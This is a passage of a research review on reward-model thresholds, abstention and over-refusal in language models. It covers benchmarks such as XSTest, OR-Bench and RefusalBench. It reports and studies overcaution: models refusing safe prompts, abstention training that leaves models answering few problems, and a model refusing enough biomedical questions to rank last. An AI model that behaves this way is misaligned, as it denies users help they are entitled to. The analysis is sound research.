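Rho and Lee call a reply acceptable if its score, R, is above zero. A rater who can only accept or reject the reply accepts it with probability σ(R), where σ is the logistic function. This probability is 50% when R is zero, so an acceptable reply is one that more than half of raters would accept. A developer who wants 90% of raters to accept a reply would need a score of about 2.2.

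Developers have to keep the original proportion of rejections in the data. Suppose raters reject every candidate 20% of the time, and a developer resamples the data to raise this to 50%, as people often do when one class is rare. By Rho and Lee's formula, every score then falls by log 4 ≈ 1.4, and many acceptable replies drop below zero.

The model also treats the noise in each reply's value as independent. According to the formula, a rater who sees five replies that each score −1 has a 65% chance of accepting one, compared with 27% if they see only one such reply. That is plausible for five very different replies. If the replies are near-copies, as samples from one dialogue model can be, a rater who dislikes one will probably dislike them all.

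### A threshold that rises with the number of samples

Even with a meaningful zero, the highest of 32 scores is more likely than a single score to be positive by luck. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as the system draws more samples. They set it as follows:

1. Sample 150 replies to each of several hundred prompts and count how many score above zero.
2. Keep the prompts for which a statistical test rules out an acceptance rate of 5% or more. With 150 replies, these are the prompts where at most one reply scores above zero.
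3. Pool the scores of all replies to these hard prompts. Let F(s) be the share of scores at or below s.
4. For N samples, choose the threshold τ so that F(τ)ᴺ = F(0). If the result is negative, use zero.

F(τ)ᴺ is the probability that none of N samples scores above τ. The rule therefore makes the chance that at least one of N samples passes equal to the chance that a single sample scores above zero. If 1% of scores on hard prompts are above zero, only about 0.06% are above the threshold for 16 samples. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for four samples, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

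The weakness is that the method uses the reward model's own scores to identify hard prompts. If the model scores the bad replies to a prompt too highly, that prompt counts as easy and never enters the calibration, even though it is the kind of prompt that needs a higher threshold.

When a user sends a message, the system works in batches:

1. It generates a batch of replies and adds them to any earlier ones.
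2. It compares the highest score so far with the threshold for the total number of samples drawn.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the system sends that reply and stops.
4. Otherwise it generates another batch, until it has used up its budget.
5. If nothing has passed by then, it sends its best reply anyway or abstains.

Rho and Lee call this setting a guardrail. They also tried a faster version that fixes the threshold at zero and stops as soon as any reply looks acceptable.

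### What the experiment found

The experiment was small and used no human raters. The researchers trained a 270-million-parameter language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier gave each review a "true" score from −1 to 1, and reviews above zero counted as acceptable. To simulate a rater's choice, the researchers added Gumbel noise to the scores of two reviews and the outside option, then recorded the highest. The simulated choices therefore matched the reward model's assumptions exactly, which real people's choices won't.

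Rho and Lee count a false acceptance when the top reply scores above zero but is unacceptable. With ordinary best-of-n, false acceptances rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. The guardrail, using up to two batches of 16, reduced them to 63, while the mean true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The paper reports a test of 1,000 prompts, but the outcomes in its results table add up to 2,000 for each method, so the 210 false acceptances are either 21% or 10.5% of prompts.

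The mean true score makes the guardrail look almost free. The full counts show what it costs:

| Method | Acceptable replies sent | Unacceptable replies sent | Acceptable replies withheld | Unacceptable replies withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, always send | 1,613 | 387 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 32, withhold scores below zero | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
| Guardrail | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |

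Withholding replies that score below zero stops 177 unacceptable replies and loses only 74 acceptable ones. Moving from there to the guardrail stops another 147 unacceptable replies, but users receive 486 fewer acceptable ones. Most of the benefit of the outside option may therefore come from simply having a meaningful zero. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of working in batches from that of the higher threshold, because the 210 false acceptances for best-of-32 are counted at a threshold of zero.

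The faster version cut the average time per prompt from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. It had 225 false acceptances, slightly more than best-of-32.

### Do false acceptances keep rising?

Rho and Lee argue that false acceptances on hard prompts must rise with n. Nearly every new reply to a hard prompt is bad. Adding a bad reply can replace a good winner with a bad one, but it can't turn a false acceptance into a correct choice. They add the important condition that n isn't "sufficiently large".

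Iyengar derives exact formulas for what happens as n grows. If the system sends a random reply from those that pass the check, the probability that it sends an acceptable one is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

where s is the share of all replies that pass, and a is the share that pass and are acceptable. As n grows, this approaches a/s, the precision of the check. False acceptances rise too, but they level off at 1 − a/s.

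With top-score selection, the outcome depends on which replies get the highest scores. For example, suppose that 2% of replies are acceptable, and that the check passes 90% of those and 5% of the rest. If no reply passes, the system abstains. Suppose also that 40% of acceptable replies get a very high score, but only 0.1% of unacceptable ones do.

| Samples | Nothing passes | False acceptances, random passing reply | False acceptances, top-scoring reply |
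|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 76% | 18% | 18% |
| 16 | 33% | 49% | 46% |
| 32 | 11% | 65% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 73% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 73% | 11% |

Rho and Lee's argument holds for both methods up to about 35 samples. Beyond that, top-score selection improves because larger pools are more likely to contain a very high-scoring reply, and most such replies are acceptable. If the highest scores went mainly to bad replies, for example because the scorer overrated fabricated sources, false acceptances would keep rising.

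Drawing more samples also has opposite effects depending on whether the system can abstain. A system that must reply would send an unacceptable reply 98% of the time with one sample, and much less often with 32. Over the same range, that rate rises from 5% to more than half for a system that can abstain, because it sends unacceptable replies in many cases where it would have correctly abstained. This may also explain why false acceptances and the mean true score rose together in the film-review experiment.

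Programming offers a more realistic test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran many more tests to find the programs that were still wrong. The proportion of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy tasks in the first few attempts, which left the hard ones, where wrong programs are more likely to pass the basic tests.

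The researchers then counted 1 point for a correct program and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. Errors increased at very different rates between models, and the researchers could not explain why.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts recheck mathematics answers that had passed an automatic check. Of the passing answers that took the model two attempts, 28% were wrong, compared with 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two language models doing the same recheck flagged only 24.4% and 12.6% of the answers in the last group as wrong. A passing reply therefore deserves less trust the more attempts it took, which supports Rho and Lee's rising threshold.

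### What to do instead, and when it pays

If no candidate passes, the system can abstain, ask the user a question or hand the conversation to a person. The right choice depends on why the candidates failed. In the blood-pressure example, asking "Which tablet is it?" helps if the system could give a good answer once it knew the drug's name, but wastes time if the model knows nothing about missed doses. Rho and Lee suggest handing over to a person when a customer-service bot can produce only replies that follow company policy but won't satisfy the customer. The fallback must also be acceptable, and a bare refusal to a worried patient may not be.

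Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, says when a fallback is better than an answer. Let p be the probability that the best reply is acceptable, b the benefit of sending it if it is, c the cost of sending it if it isn't, and v the value of the fallback. Answering pays if p × b − (1 − p) × c > v, which means

p > (c + v) / (b + c)

With b = 1, c = 4 and a fallback worth nothing, the system should answer only if p is above 80%. If handing over to a person is worth 0.6, the threshold rises to 92%. A chatbot backed by a good helpdesk should therefore answer fewer questions itself. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies this idea to text generation by letting the model stop at any word and trigger a fallback, for which it receives a fixed reward. The fixed reward is a simplification, since a handover is worth less when nobody is on duty.

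For a reward model with an outside option, the rule becomes a threshold on the score R. If the fallback has zero value, the system should send a reply only if R > log(c/b), where b is the benefit of a good reply and c is the harm of a bad one. Rho and Lee's threshold of zero is therefore right only when b and c are equal. If c is four times b, the threshold should be about 1.4. It should be somewhat higher for the best of many samples, because that reply's score is probably inflated by luck.

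### Teaching models to abstain

The simplest method is to tell the model when to abstain, but the models tested so far follow such instructions badly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. When the prompt told them to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%. With that line in place, the required probability had almost no effect, and raising it from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

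Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to predict whether an answer from Qwen3-14B, an open language model, was correct. The system showed the answer only if the predicted probability was above a threshold of 65% or 85%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the system answered 30.9% of questions with the selector, compared with 20.2% with a simpler filter based on the original model's own estimate. The share of those answers that were wrong was 14.5% with the selector and 23.0% with the filter.

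On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector still did better than the filter, but 43% of the answers it let through were wrong. Under the study's scoring rule, never answering would have scored better. Moon found the same weakness in an external threshold calibrated on TriviaQA. With a required probability of 75%, it scored worse than never answering on another set of questions. Developers should therefore recalibrate such a threshold whenever users start asking different kinds of questions.

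Another approach is to reward the language model for abstaining during training. A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". By Chow's rule, the model should then answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *TIAR* that the harm of needless abstention depends on the question. If a share p of the model's attempts succeed, abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p but gives up an expected gain of p, so its net value is 1 − 2p. They use this value to adjust the training signal, discouraging abstention on easy questions and encouraging it on hard ones. The adjusted method beat the common scheme on 17 of 31 test sets, a small advantage from a single training run.

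Training a model to decline questions can easily make it too cautious. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to decline unanswerable questions and then explain or ask about what is missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model was best at spotting unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply. The strongest penalty tested worked better than a milder one.

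Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that rewarding a model for abstaining can make it stop answering most problems. They trained a small model on school mathematics and gave it some credit for "I don't know". At the start, 70% of its answers were correct, so an attempt earned 0.7 on average if a correct answer was worth 1. When the credit was far enough above 0.7, every run ended with the model answering at most 20% of problems. Ideally, the model would have kept answering the problems it found easy, but training on one problem also changes how readily it answers others, so learning to abstain on some problems can make it abstain on easy ones too.

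How often a model abstains also depends on how strict the judge providing its rewards is. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a language model judged whether another model's answers were correct. With the judge at its default setting and a generous credit for abstaining, the trained model was right on 50% of questions, wrong on 33% and abstained on 17%. With a strict judge, it was right on 33%, wrong on 4% and abstained on 63%. A lenient judge accepts many wrong answers, so the model gains little by abstaining. These results come from only one or two training runs per setting.

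Developers can also train the reward model to recognise when abstaining is best. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, gave four language models questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and ten retrieved passages. In half the cases, the researchers removed the passage containing the answer and counted a reply that declined to answer as better than any attempt. Training on these and similar comparisons raised reward models' accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points.

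The gain depended on balancing the length of replies, because refusals tend to be short and a model can learn to judge by length alone. The test set had only 156 comparisons, labelled by another language model. The study measured how well the reward models rank replies, but not how often a complete system abstains correctly.

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a reply's score alone doesn't show whether it is good enough to send. One possible workaround is to add "I don't have enough information to answer that" to every pool of candidates. Comparisons determine the differences between candidates' scores, so the system can send an answer only when it scores higher than this abstention. This works only if the training data contain enough comparisons between answers and abstentions, which ordinary preference data may not.

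### What abstaining costs users

Every threshold that stops bad replies also stops some good ones. The table puts the results on a common scale, and its last column shows how many good replies users lose for each bad one they avoid.

| Change | Good replies lost | Bad replies avoided | Lost per bad reply avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho and Lee: withhold scores below zero instead of always sending | 74 | 177 | 0.4 |
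| Rho and Lee: guardrail instead of a threshold of zero | 486 | 147 | 3.3 |
| Terven and colleagues: selector instead of the model's own decision, per 100 trivia questions | 19 | 30 | 0.6 |
| *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*: strict judge instead of the default, per 100 questions | 17 | 29 | 0.6 |

If the fallback has no value, each change is worthwhile when the ratio of a bad reply's harm to a good reply's benefit exceeds the number in the last column. Three of the four changes would be worthwhile even if the harm were somewhat smaller than the benefit. The guardrail is worthwhile only if the harm is at least 3.3 times the benefit, which is easy to believe for advice about medicines but much less so for film reviews.

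Handing a conversation over to a person reduces the loss to users but creates work for staff. The guardrail withheld 884 of 2,000 replies, so a company that handed over whenever it withheld a reply would send 44% of conversations to its staff. The system already had an acceptable reply in 62% of those conversations.

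## Why the conflict is sharpest on hard datasets

In most conversations, the most helpful reply is also acceptable. If a user asks how to poach an egg, the system can send the best instructions it has, and no safety check has any reason to object. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, note that prompts drawn at random from standard datasets lead to very few refusals. Helpfulness and acceptability come apart on hard datasets, and a dataset can be hard in two ways:

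- It is full of hard prompts, for which the system rarely produces an acceptable reply.
- It is full of borderline prompts, which are harmless but look harmful, or whose answers have both proper and harmful uses.

On a hard prompt, the system's best available reply may be that it can't answer. If the model could solve the problem, helpfulness and acceptability would not conflict.

On a borderline prompt, the system can usually write a good answer but has to choose whether to send it. Lack of ability therefore doesn't explain the conflict between helpfulness and acceptability, and researchers have looked for other causes.

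An average over ordinary prompts hides the conflict. If one prompt in 200 is borderline and a system refuses 30% of those, it over-refuses only 0.15% of all prompts, which looks close to perfect. Researchers have to collect borderline prompts on purpose to see the conflict.

How easy a question is also depends on the system. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares four models on biomedical questions. Three of them refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused so many that it came last on several tests, although it led on the questions it did answer. On one set of medical exam questions, it missed 258, and the other three models all answered the same 215 of those correctly.

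### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, with 25 prompts in each of ten types. Some use a word with a second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some place violence in a safe setting such as a video game, and some ask for private details of fictional characters. The dataset also has 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by changing killing a Python process to killing a person. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

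Three models from 2023 were tested, and every reply was labelled by hand. A partial refusal mixes refusing with answering. For example, a model might say it is unsafe to kill time at an airport and then suggest ways to pass the time.

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
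| Llama 2 without it | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

Meta's open model Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe settings when used with its original system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before the conversation. Meta removed the prompt after this and other criticism.

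Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to trigger words. If "killing" appears mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, a model can learn to refuse any request that contains the word. They couldn't check this because Meta had not published the training data. Size alone did not prevent the refusals, since the Llama 2 model had ten times as many parameters as Mistral's.

XSTest is easy for current models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent the XSTest prompts to six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. Each model refused between one and seven of the 250 safe prompts (0.4% to 2.8%). *ORFuzz* (2025) had already reported three small open models that refused none. But a low refusal rate on safe prompts can't show that a model tells safe prompts from unsafe ones. The original Mistral model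 refused almost no safe prompts because it rarely refused anything.

### OR-Bench

Cui and colleagues wanted a larger and harder test, so they had language models write it:

1. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.
2. It rewrote each one as five prompts that should look harmful but be safe to answer.
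3. Three other language models voted on whether each new prompt was safe. If they voted against it, an unrestricted model answered the prompt, and the voters kept the prompt if they found the answer safe.
4. From the resulting 80,000 prompts, the researchers picked about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. This is the hard subset.

Cui and colleagues also collected 600 harmful prompts as a check. On the hard subset, refusal rates varied widely among the models of 2024. Llama 2's largest version refused 96.0% of prompts, Claude 3 Opus 91.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8%, GPT-4o 6.7% and Llama 3.1 70B 3.0%. The high figures overstate how often models refuse in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that models, including some of those tested, had already refused. They recommend the full set of 80,000 prompts as a better guide to normal use.

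Jordan found that the six models of August 2026 still refused between 6.2% and 32.8% of the prompts in the hard subset. A separate filter blocked another 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5.

Some of these refusals are correct. *DDOR* (2026) points to a prompt in the hard subset that asks how to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. Cui and colleagues estimated that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, only 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful. At that rate, the 80,000 prompts that passed would include 1,440 harmful ones, which is more than the total number of prompts in the hard subset. Models refuse harmful prompts far more often than harmless ones, so selecting for refusals would put many of the mislabelled prompts in the hard subset. A model that refuses 6% of that subset may be making few mistakes or none.

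Human judgement doesn't settle every case either. *ORFuzz* reports that people interpret over-refusal in different ways, and that the labels in existing over-refusal datasets often differ from people's judgements.

### Labels that reward refusing

One explanation for the conflict is that developers accidentally trained it into their models. Crowd workers collected two kinds of data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic study that reported rising Elo ratings for best-of-n. For the helpfulness data, they asked the model for help with a task and picked the better of two replies. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, and the researchers then trained the reward model to prefer the less harmful one.

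Under this rule, a flat refusal beats nearly any reply that engages with the request, because it does no harm. The workers also steered each conversation towards worse behaviour, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of thoughtful answers to dangerous questions. As a result, the reward model learned little about how to respond to such questions beyond what to avoid.

Refusing is easy to learn, and early models trained on this data learned to do it too readily. They gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues compared the scores these models received during training with the scores of replies in the original data. The models' scores had reached the extreme top of the range on harmful prompts, but were in the middle on ordinary requests and could still improve.

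The researchers partly fixed this by including more ordinary requests in training. They also proposed asking workers to pick the best reply to a harmful request, so that a model could learn to explain why the request is harmful and talk the user out of it. They called such a model a "hostage negotiator".

If this explanation is right, better labels would reduce evasiveness in a model of the same size. It is a good explanation of what the researchers saw, but they didn't test it by collecting better labels and training a second model for comparison. Later work does show that training matters a great deal. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), a new training method cut unwarranted refusals from 21.5% to 10.0% in human evaluation.

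Labels like these make a system that ranks candidates less helpful, even when the language model itself generates mostly helpful replies. If the reward model has learned to score refusals highest whenever a prompt sounds dangerous, top-score selection will send a refusal even if only one of the 16 candidates is a refusal.

### Two aims in one network

Anthropic's researchers also trained reward models on helpfulness comparisons alone and tested them on harmlessness comparisons. These models did much worse than chance, as did models trained on harmlessness and tested on helpfulness. Training a model to judge summaries as well did not reduce its performance. A reward model can therefore learn more than one skill at a time, and the conflict arises because the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favour opposite replies.

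Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the cause inside the network. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's 2022 data, a third on the helpfulness comparisons, a third on the harmlessness comparisons and a third on both. The models came in six sizes from two families, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with three training runs for each combination of size and training set. One test used pairs of replies to XSTest prompts, in which the right choice was sometimes the refusal and sometimes the answer.

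| Trained on | Correct when refusing is right | Correct when answering is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness comparisons | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The average column is calculated from the other two. The models trained for one aim had hardly learned to tell the prompts apart. One nearly always preferred the refusal and the other nearly always preferred the answer, so each averaged about the same as guessing. The models trained on both sets scored lower in each column than the model trained for that aim, but their averages were far higher.

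Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise what the combined models lost. They define retention as the share of comparisons the combined model got right among those that at least one of the two specialists got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. The combined models retained simple abilities best, scoring 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions, compared with 0.24 on one set designed to catch replies that only look helpful.

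Most of the apparent loss in these averages comes from how the measure works. The specialists tend to make opposite choices, so one of them is right on almost every comparison, if only because it always picks the same kind of reply. Retention is therefore close to the combined model's accuracy, which was 50% on the helpfulness tasks and 61% on the harmlessness tasks. The low figures show that small reward models are poor at these tasks, but they are weaker evidence that training on both aims made the models worse.

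The researchers then searched for the neurons responsible. In each specialist, they ablated (set to zero) the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. The harmlessness models lost 12 points on harmlessness tasks and improved slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpfulness models lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support one aim and suppress the other.

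A simpler explanation for the gains is that ablation damaged the models and pushed them towards guessing, which improves the accuracy of a model that was wrong nearly every time. After ablation, the harmlessness models' accuracy rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on the XSTest pairs where answering was right, and fell from 98.7% to 71.2% where refusing was right. Both figures moved towards 50%, as they would if the models had merely lost their strong preference for refusals.

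The best evidence concerns neurons that both specialists used heavily. The specialists' sets of heavily used neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Ablating the shared neurons in the combined models lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while ablating the neurons particular to either specialist lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

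To find out what the shared neurons did, the researchers used patching, copying the neurons' activations from each specialist into the combined model. They scored each task +1 if the two patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect.

| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −0.500 | −0.039 |
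| Random comparison for the shared neurons | 0.375 | 0.088 |

On harmlessness tasks, the same neurons pushed the combined model in opposite directions depending on whether they had the helpfulness specialist's activations or the harmlessness specialist's. On helpfulness tasks, the effect was too close to zero to mean much.

If the two aims do compete for the same neurons, the conflict should be weaker in a larger network, which has more of them. Anthropic's results fit this. When its researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Findings from GPT-2 may therefore not apply to the far larger reward models of 2026.

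The training data is also a problem because raters in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons prefer refusals almost by default when a prompt is harmful. The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the data would therefore train any network towards opposite behaviors, however many neurons it had. Patching shows where the small models store the conflict, but it can't show whether shared neurons cause it or only reflect contradictory labels. Training the same networks on better harmlessness labels would distinguish these explanations.

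### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

The most useful explanation for XSTest and OR-Bench comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Imagine that a system gives each request a number for how harmful it seems, and refuses everything above a cut-off. Harmless requests have numbers spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful requests have a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. Two quantities then describe the system:

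- Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It measures how well the system tells harmful from harmless.
- Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower c means that the system refuses more of everything.

If H is the share of harmful requests that the system refuses and F is the share of harmless ones it refuses, then

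H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Researchers who have measured H and F can work backwards with the inverse function z:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

| Sensitivity | Cut-off | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Midway | 77% | 23% |
| 1.5 | Half a unit lower | 89% | 40% |
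| 1.5 | Low enough to catch 99% | 99% | 80% |
| 3 | Midway | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | Low enough to catch 99% | 99% | 25% |
| 4 | Low enough to catch 99% | 99% | 5% |

At a sensitivity of 1.5, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Only higher sensitivity reduces both. The table also shows that a developer who insists on catching 99% of harmful requests has to refuse a quarter of the harmless ones even at a sensitivity of 3, which would be excellent by most other standards.

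The conflict shows up on borderline data because the curves overlap there. In ordinary conversation, the curves are far apart, since a request for a poached egg looks nothing like a request for a bomb, and almost any sensible cut-off works. XSTest and OR-Bench deliberately use borderline prompts, so a system with the same cut-off will make many more mistakes on them.

The formulas also apply to the older results. If we count only full refusals on XSTest, Llama 2's sensitivity was about 2.9 with its system prompt and 3.0 without it, and its bias was −1.1 with the prompt and −0.4 without it. The prompt made Llama 2 refuse more often, but didn't make it better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Mistral's safety prompt, by contrast, raised its sensitivity from about 1.7 to 2.5.

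In an even clearer case from OR-Bench, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 62% of the harmful prompts and 12.7% of the safe prompts in the hard subset. When Cui and colleagues told it to be helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the safe ones. These appear to be percentage points, which would put its refusal rates at roughly 97% and 68%. Its sensitivity was about 1.4 with and without the instruction.

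Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Differences in bias would also explain this correlation. Harmful prompts mislabelled as safe in the hard subset may have strengthened it, because a model that correctly refuses harmful requests would refuse those too.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested the idea directly in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each priority came in a vague version, an explicit one, and an explicit one with instructions for when the model was unsure. They gave ten open models 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every system prompt. Because of the cost, they gave GPT-6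 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 XSTest requests.

The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity each factor explained, after excluding what the other factors explained.

| Factor | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it was | 91% | 94% |
| The priority in the system prompt | 8% | 29% |
| How explicit the system prompt was | 1% | 19% |

Telling models to refuse unsafe requests gave the lowest average bias (0.302), and telling them to answer directly gave the highest (0.553). The difference went in the same direction in all 13 models. At the study's average sensitivity of about 2.37, a model told to refuse unsafe requests would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, while a model told to answer directly would refuse 74% and 4%. Explicit instructions made models refuse more but had no reliable effect on how well they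 distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

Sensitivity ranged from about 1.0 to 3.0 among the open models, and newer models tended to score higher. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 reached 2.94, compared with 2.35 for the older, 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The three proprietary models scored between 2.88 and 4.08, but they were tested on so few requests that a few different replies could change their ranking. The open models were also tested on a second set containing only harmful requests.

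The labels are a weak point. A small language model classified each reply without seeing the request, and a person who checked 105 replies from the proprietary models agreed with its labels on only 69%. Most disagreements were about replies that offer a safe alternative, which this analysis counts as not refusing. The labelling errors make the exact sensitivities doubtful, but they are less likely to have produced a shift in bias that was consistent across 13 models.

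If weak discrimination is the main cause, better models should reduce both kinds of mistake, and stricter instructions should mostly reduce one kind while increasing the other. Good evidence supports the prediction about instructions, though Mistral's safety prompt is a partial exception.

### When the useful detail is the dangerous one

Some conflicts would remain even if a system understood every request perfectly. Cui and colleagues repeat an example from OpenAI in which a shop owner asks about popular shoplifting methods to look out for them. A thief could use the same list. Whether the request is acceptable depends on the sender's purpose, which the system can't confirm from the text because anyone can type that they own a shop. When two people send identical words, the system gives their requests the same score, so its sensitivity to the difference between them is zero.

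The best a system can do is consider everyone who might plausibly send that message. By the same arithmetic as in Chow's rule, the average value of answering is (1 − q) × b − q × h, where q is the share of senders who would misuse the answer, b is its benefit to an honest sender, and h is the harm a dishonest sender would do with it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a full answer has a benefit of 1 and a harm of 1,000. A general answer that leaves out the riskiest details has a benefit of 0.6 and a harm of 20, and a refusal is worth 0.

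| Share of senders who would misuse the answer | Full answer | General answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1% | −9.0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 10% | −99 | −1.5 | 0 |

The prompt and the three candidates are the same in every row, but each row has a different best reply. The full answer is always the most helpful for the honest sender, but it is acceptable only in the first row. Nothing about the candidates explains this difference, so a scoring model that sees only the conversation and the reply can't determine whether the full answer is acceptable without an estimate of q.

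Biology has many requests of this kind. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins, and the prompts in each set differ only in the target. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a common human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on an official US list of dangerous agents. Knowing how to bind a toxin could help someone make an antidote, but a system may refuse to give detailed help with anything on that list.

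The researchers gave every prompt to each of 19 models five times, and the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They then measured how well each model separated risky targets from harmless ones using Youden's J, which is the refusal rate for risky targets minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often, so a higher refusal rate did not necessarily mean better separation.

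At the highest risk level, nine of the 18 leading models also tended to give partial help with warnings, much like the general answer in the invented example, instead of answering fully or refusing. A test that counts only refusals would miss these partial answers.

*RefusalBench* shows how differently developers handle sensitive requests, but it can't show how many of those requests involve a real conflict. The researchers assigned risk levels from official lists of organisms and toxins, without estimating what harm an answer could do. A high J therefore means that a model refuses requests about what is on the lists, which is a mistake when the request comes from a scientist working on an antidote.

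### How much of the conflict better models can remove

Three of the four explanations describe problems that developers can fix. Where labels reward refusing, developers need new labels more than a better model. Competition between aims inside a reward model seems to fade as the network grows, though the evidence is mainly from 2022. Better models would most clearly help with weak discrimination, because higher sensitivity reduces both false acceptances and over-refusals.

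When helpfulness and acceptability really conflict, someone has to decide how much risk to accept, because no model can infer a sender's purpose from words that honest and dishonest people would both use. A better model can still write a general answer that keeps more of the benefit and less of the risk, and a company can check who its users are.

Results since 2023 suggest that most of the conflict on the early test sets was fixable. Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused more than a third of XSTest's safe prompts, while the models of August 2026 refused almost none. However, some drops in over-refusal came from models becoming more willing to answer prompts in general, including harmful ones. The first tested version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset and the last refused 12.7%, but the last version also answered 38% of the harmful prompts.

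Newer models aren't always more discerning, either. Weidener and colleagues found that the J of Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting the risky targets. They also found that 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. They attribute these refusals to the service through which developers access the models, not to case-by-case reasoning by the models. If a separate filter decides what to refuse, it makes no difference whether the language model could tell an antidote from a weapon.

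## Rules for combining a helpfulness score with an acceptability score

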